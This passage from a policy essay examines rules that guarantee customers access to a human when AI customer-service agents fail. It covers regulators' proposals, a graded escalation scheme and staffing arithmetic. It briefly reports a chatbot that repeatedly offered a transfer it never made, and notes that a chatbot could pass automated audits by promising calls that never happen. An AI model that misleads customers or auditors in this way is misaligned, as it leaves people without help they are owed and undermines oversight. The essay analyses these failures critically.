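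Huq writes about the state, and the defenders of human judgment take most of their examples from courts. A state can imprison people or stop the benefits they live on. It acts in its citizens' name, and they can't take their case to a competitor. The arguments about answerability and recognition depend heavily on these facts, so they apply to someone a benefits office accuses of fraud, but much less to someone whose new camera arrived broken.

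The arguments for a duty to provide a person apply to some private bodies as well as public ones. Ober and Tasioulas would also give people a right to a human decision in hiring and lending, because these affect their basic interests too. An insurer that refuses to pay for surgery has more power over a patient than many public offices do, and some US states now require a person to approve such a refusal. Elliott objects that Pollick had no comparable right over her $125, and wants access to a person with authority in every consumer transaction. That amount is too small to justify court-like safeguards, but losing it could leave someone short of food for a week.

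Pollick had a case for a person mainly because the chatbot failed. If an AI agent had returned her money when she first asked, she would have had little reason to want a person. If it had instead accused her of inventing the theft, she would have had good reason to demand one, even if the agent was usually right about fraud.

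## What a rule for human fallback should require

A rule that only gives customers a right to speak to a person leaves the company to decide when the right applies, how long customers wait and what the person can do for them. PayPal could have argued that its chatbot complied with such a rule because it kept offering to connect Amy Pollick to a person, even though it never did. A useful rule has to specify these details, and most of them should depend on how much harm a mistake or a delay could do.

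### What regulators have published

On 20 October 2026, New York City's consumer protection department proposed one of the most detailed rules on human fallback so far. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, says it would require companies to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot can't do what they ask. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes a weaker duty. If a company with an automated system offered no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation unless the company proved otherwise. Companies would normally comply by letting customers join a queue in a single step, such as pressing 0, and telling them the estimated wait. But when nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, they could offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form or an email address.

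The proposal covers old phone menus as well as AI agents. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 from the third violation. Companies would also owe restitution to customers they harmed. The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

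Under the UK Competition and Markets Authority's March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a company is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges, and the company must not make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights. Breaking consumer law can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, a more serious threat than New York's. But the guidance sets no rule on escalation to a human. Reviewing last month's refund chats may reveal a mistake that affects thousands of people, but it won't help a customer who is stuck in a chat today.

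Companies' own commitments tend to be vague, like Klarna's promise that customers would always be able to reach a human.

### When customers can ask

A rule could let customers reach a person whenever they ask, or only after the automated service has failed. The Illinois bill *HB3653* would require companies to offer a person at the start of an automated call or text conversation during business hours. California's food delivery law requires a person only after the automated system has failed.

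A rule for human fallback should let customers ask for a person at any time, because if that right depended on the AI failing, the company would decide what counts as failure. The rule should also require the company to offer a person at early signs of trouble, such as a second rejected answer, because a right to ask mostly helps confident customers and late takeovers often go badly.

AI agents can also report when they can't handle a task. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI agents, requires an agent that stops to give a reason, such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority. An agent that stops too often may lack the right tools or information. A regulator should also be suspicious of an agent that almost never stops, since it may be guessing.

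It is harder to decide whether a company may make one automated attempt before connecting a customer who has asked for a person. Gartner advises companies not to make AI a required first step for every problem, but a single short attempt may be reasonable if it often resolves the problem. Brinsa reports that New York City cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes.

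Suppose 3,000 customers ask for a person, the AI agent's attempt to help first takes two minutes, and an employee would need eight minutes for each case. At the 58% success rate for returns, the attempt saves employees 232 hours and wastes 42 hours for customers whose cases the AI agent can't resolve. At the 17% rate for billing disputes, it saves employees 68 hours and wastes 83 hours of customers' time. The attempt is therefore easy to defend for returns but hard to defend for billing disputes, unless the company can show that its current AI agent does much better.

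### Information, authority and penalties

The employee who takes over needs a record of what has happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends passing on the original request word for word, what the AI has tried, why it is escalating, enough detail to continue from the same point, and a suggested next step. The customer's exact words are especially important, because an AI agent that has misunderstood a problem will probably summarise it wrongly too.

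Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce already sell tools that pass the conversation, or a summary of it, to an employee. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that these tools don't establish whether the employee has understood the case. To check this, the employee could begin by restating the problem so that the customer can correct any mistakes. Customers should also be able to see the record before the transfer, since some will have told a chatbot things they don't want to tell a person.

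How much authority the person should have is more contentious. While California was considering its law, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators to clarify whether the person had to be able to resolve the problem or could be any employee. The final law allows any customer service worker, but a better rule would require someone who can approve more than the AI agent can. If the AI agent can refund up to $50 and most disputes are below $300, the company could let employees refund up to $300 and send larger claims to a supervisor.

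The rule should forbid companies from penalizing customers who ask for a person, whether by charging a fee, treating the request as a sign of dishonesty, or using it to set prices. Discounts for using AI are harder to judge, because a $5 discount for using the chatbot has much the same effect as a $5 fee for a person. A reasonable compromise is to allow discounts on new purchases but not when a customer is trying to correct the company's mistake.

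### A graded rule

A rule should send some cases to a person even if the customer doesn't ask, and it could select them by subject. Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*, written by an employee of a compliance company, recommends guaranteed human handling for cases such as missing deliveries, fraud claims and security problems. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee names legal rights, disputed transactions, debts and healthcare as areas where getting stuck in a chatbot loop can be especially harmful.

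Lists like these are easy to apply but can misjudge individual cases. An AI agent could refund a missing pizza in seconds, while someone whose insulin hasn't arrived may need a person urgently. Companies would do better to ask how much a mistake would harm this customer, whether they could reverse it in time, and whether the customer is distressed or in danger. The most worrying answer should determine the level.

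| Level | How the customer reaches a person | Longest wait | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: a mistake would be cheap and easy to reverse | On request, after at most one short automated attempt | 15 minutes, or a callback within one business day | Correct the record and give an ordinary refund |
| Serious: a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse, or the customer is distressed | The company offers a person at the start, or as soon as the distress shows | 5 minutes, or a callback within an hour if the customer prefers | Change the decision, or get someone else to change it before the harm occurs |
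| Dangerous: someone may come to serious harm | The company transfers the customer without waiting for a request | None, at any hour | Stay with the customer and get emergency help |

When a customer asks where a parcel is, the problem is routine, and an AI agent can usually answer faster than a person. But if the driver has recorded a delivery that never took place, the customer needs someone who can look beyond that record. California's food delivery law partly addresses this by putting the burden of proof on the platform, which can refuse a refund only if it can show that the customer was responsible or has evidence of fraud. Under that rule, many customers would never need to ask for a person.

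A frozen bank account can leave a customer unable to buy food or pay rent, so the bank should offer a person at the start of the contact, including at night and at weekends. The employee needs to be able to check the caller's identity, because the bank may be right to suspect fraud and the caller may be the thief. The employee also needs the power to lift a mistaken freeze and, if the check will take days, to release enough money for essentials.

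A claimant who is denied a benefit needs someone to explain the refusal and accept missing evidence, and a reviewer who can reverse the decision. These may be different people. The first can be available within minutes, but the second may need days to read the file. If the refusal stops money that the claimant lives on, the office should keep paying until the review is over, because it can try to recover two weeks of overpayments later but can't undo an eviction.

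If someone phones an energy company about a debt and says they want to kill themselves, the software should immediately transfer the call to an employee, who should stay on the line until a crisis service or the emergency services take over. A small company without night staff could arrange for a crisis service to take these calls directly. California already requires companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, to have self-harm protocols, according to Contact Center Pipeline, but most customer service chatbots have a different purpose.

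The rule should produce no more false alarms than staff can handle. Suppose that five of 10,000 contacts involve a real crisis, and that software flags all five along with 1% of the others. It would transfer about 100 people unnecessarily. At eight minutes each, those transfers would take employees around 13 hours, or less than two shifts.

The evidence supports some parts of this rule much better than others.

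| Part of the rule | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A person on request | Almost nine in ten customers in two surveys wanted the option | Whether the law should guarantee it |
| An offer at early signs of failure | At Alibaba, early takeovers led to fewer repeat contacts than late ones | Which signs count |
| One automated attempt in routine cases | Older chatbots resolved far more returns than billing disputes | How long the attempt may last |
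| Levels based on cost, reversibility and distress | Some for cost and distress, almost none for reversibility | Where each level begins |
| Limits of 5 and 15 minutes | One survey on how long people say they would wait | The exact limits |
| Authority to change the decision | Customers with recurring problems gained little from explanations without solutions | How much each employee may approve |
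| Transfer without a request in danger | Four voice systems closed 59 of 60 calls from a crying caller as routine | How many false alarms to accept |
| No penalty for asking | A model of job interviews in which firms use the applicant's choice | Which fees and discounts to forbid |

The time limits have the weakest support, so regulators should treat any limit as provisional and revise it once companies report how many customers give up, and when.

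### Staffing the fallback

Suppose a company receives 10,000 contacts a day, 30% of customers ask for a person, and each conversation takes eight minutes. Employees then spend 3,000 × 8 = 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours, talking to customers each day. That would fill 50 eight-hour shifts if nobody took a break or waited for the next call. The table's last column assumes, more realistically, that employees spend 75% of their paid time in conversations.

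| Customers who ask | Conversations | Hours | Shifts without breaks or idle time | Shifts at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,500 | 200 | 25 | 33 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 400 | 50 | 67 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 800 | 100 | 133 |

Halving the requests saves the company about 33 shifts a day, but its staffing figures would look the same whether it did this by improving its AI agent or by hiding the option of a person. Staffing also depends on how long conversations last. If the AI agent takes the easy cases and the average conversation grows to 12 minutes, the same 3,000 requests need 600 hours of staff time.

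The number of requests also varies during the day. Suppose that over a ten-hour day the company receives 200, 300, 600, 500, 300, 300, 250, 200, 200 and 150 requests an hour. An employee can hold 7.5 eight-minute conversations an hour, so the company would need 80 employees talking at once to keep up in the third hour. With booked callbacks, 50 would be enough. The table shows when customers would be waiting for a call.

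| Hour | New requests | Conversations 50 employees can hold | Callbacks still owed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 375 | 225 |
| 4 | 500 | 375 | 350 |
| 5 | 300 | 375 | 275 |
| 6 | 300 | 375 | 200 |
| 7 | 250 | 375 | 75 |
| 8 | 200 | 375 | 0 |

About 12% of the day's customers would book a callback and get it two to four hours later. The company would need about 67 employees instead of 50 to allow for breaks, but without callbacks it would need about 107 at the peak. Customers with serious problems should be served first, so callbacks should go mainly to people with routine ones.

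Some customers would prefer voicemail to an AI phone system. Brinsa describes a public comment on the New York proposal from someone who had to shout at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message. The customer would have been happy with a voicemail inbox and didn't ask to talk to a person.

Callbacks spread work over the day but don't reduce it. If requests doubled to 6,000 and the company kept 50 employees, it would fall behind by another 2,250 conversations every day. Callbacks also fail when nobody answers. Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026), in *FEND*, found that a live person answered only 48.1% of a random sample of 1,000 calls made by a company's voice AI. People who have booked a call should answer more often, but the rule should still require a second attempt before the company closes the case.

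The company also needs a plan for when the AI stops working. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed, and Claude was down for almost three hours, according to ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), an article issued by a company that sells phone services. In the example, a three-hour failure would send employees about 2,100 more contacts, or 280 hours of work at the same eight minutes each. Few companies could fill 35 extra eight-hour shifts at short notice. A simple form or voicemail that works without the AI would at least let customers flag urgent problems.

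### Complying on paper

A company can meet most of these requirements formally and still keep customers from getting help. It might let customers reach a person only if they use a phrase that few would guess. Its chatbot might keep offering to transfer customers to a person without doing it, as PayPal's did. The company might also connect customers to employees who can't approve anything, or leave them on hold until they give up.

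| Obstruction | What the company can truthfully report | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden option | Few customers ask for a person | Time to a person, measured from the start of the contact |
| Repeated offers | The chatbot offers a person whenever it fails | Requests that customers abandon before reaching anyone |
| Staff without authority | Customers reach a person within minutes | Problems solved after the handover, and the retrial rate |
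| Long holds | Customers who get through are satisfied | Abandoned requests, and the longest waits as well as the average |

These measures are most useful together. Suppose 3,000 customers ask for a person, 600 give up on hold, and the other 2,400 reach an employee within 15 minutes. Employees solve the problem for 1,800 of them, but 300 of those customers return within a week. The company can report that everyone it connected waited less than 15 minutes, although only 1,500 customers, half of those who asked, got a lasting solution.

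New York's proposal would give regulators some of this information. At least once a year, companies would have to count the automated interactions resolved without a transfer to a person, and those with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. That period is too short for many refunds. If a chatbot promises a refund within five working days and it never arrives, the customer will probably come back too late to be counted. Brinsa also notes that the required logs would record whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, but not whether anyone corrected the charge.

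To fill this gap, companies could follow up a week later with a random sample of customers, including those who gave up, and ask whether the problem is solved. Companies shouldn't rely on employees to mark their own cases as resolved. They should also report the results separately for each level of the graded rule.

Software can help check the transcripts. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a way to turn written policies into automated tests, and includes a test of whether a chatbot has escalated a case. Giving the customer a phone number or a link to a support page doesn't count as escalation, but promising that a person will get in touch does. A chatbot could therefore pass by promising calls that nobody makes, so an inspector would have to compare those promises with the company's phone records.

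### When a customer's AI agent asks for a person

Customers are starting to use AI to deal with companies on their behalf. In Kumar and colleagues' sample, an AI system answered for the person in 6.9% of calls. Most of these were probably phone assistants that screen unknown callers, but similar software could phone a company and ask for a human.

An AI agent can wait on hold for hours with almost no effort from the customer. This would help people who can't spend an afternoon on the phone, but it would also remove one of the main reasons customers give up. In the staffing example, requests for a person would double if AI agents made them for 3,000 more customers.

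The drafters of current laws did not anticipate customers using software to ask for a human. The version of California's bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed defined a customer as a natural person. A company might therefore argue that a request from software doesn't count, while the customer could reply that the software only passed on their request.

The rule should treat a request from a customer's authorised agent as the customer's own. The company could ask the customer to join the call when an employee answers, particularly when it has to check someone's identity. It could also allow only one open request per problem, so that an agent can't fill the queue with duplicates. For routine problems, the company's AI agent could deal with the customer's agent first.

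Companies shouldn't be allowed to hang up on callers just because they sound like software. When Kumar and colleagues tested their detection system, it misclassified 18 of 35 AI systems as voicemail and 7 of 241 live people as automated. The test used calls from a company to customers, so the error rates could differ when customers call the company. Some people also use software to speak because of a disability, and blocking artificial voices would deny them the help the rule is supposed to guarantee.
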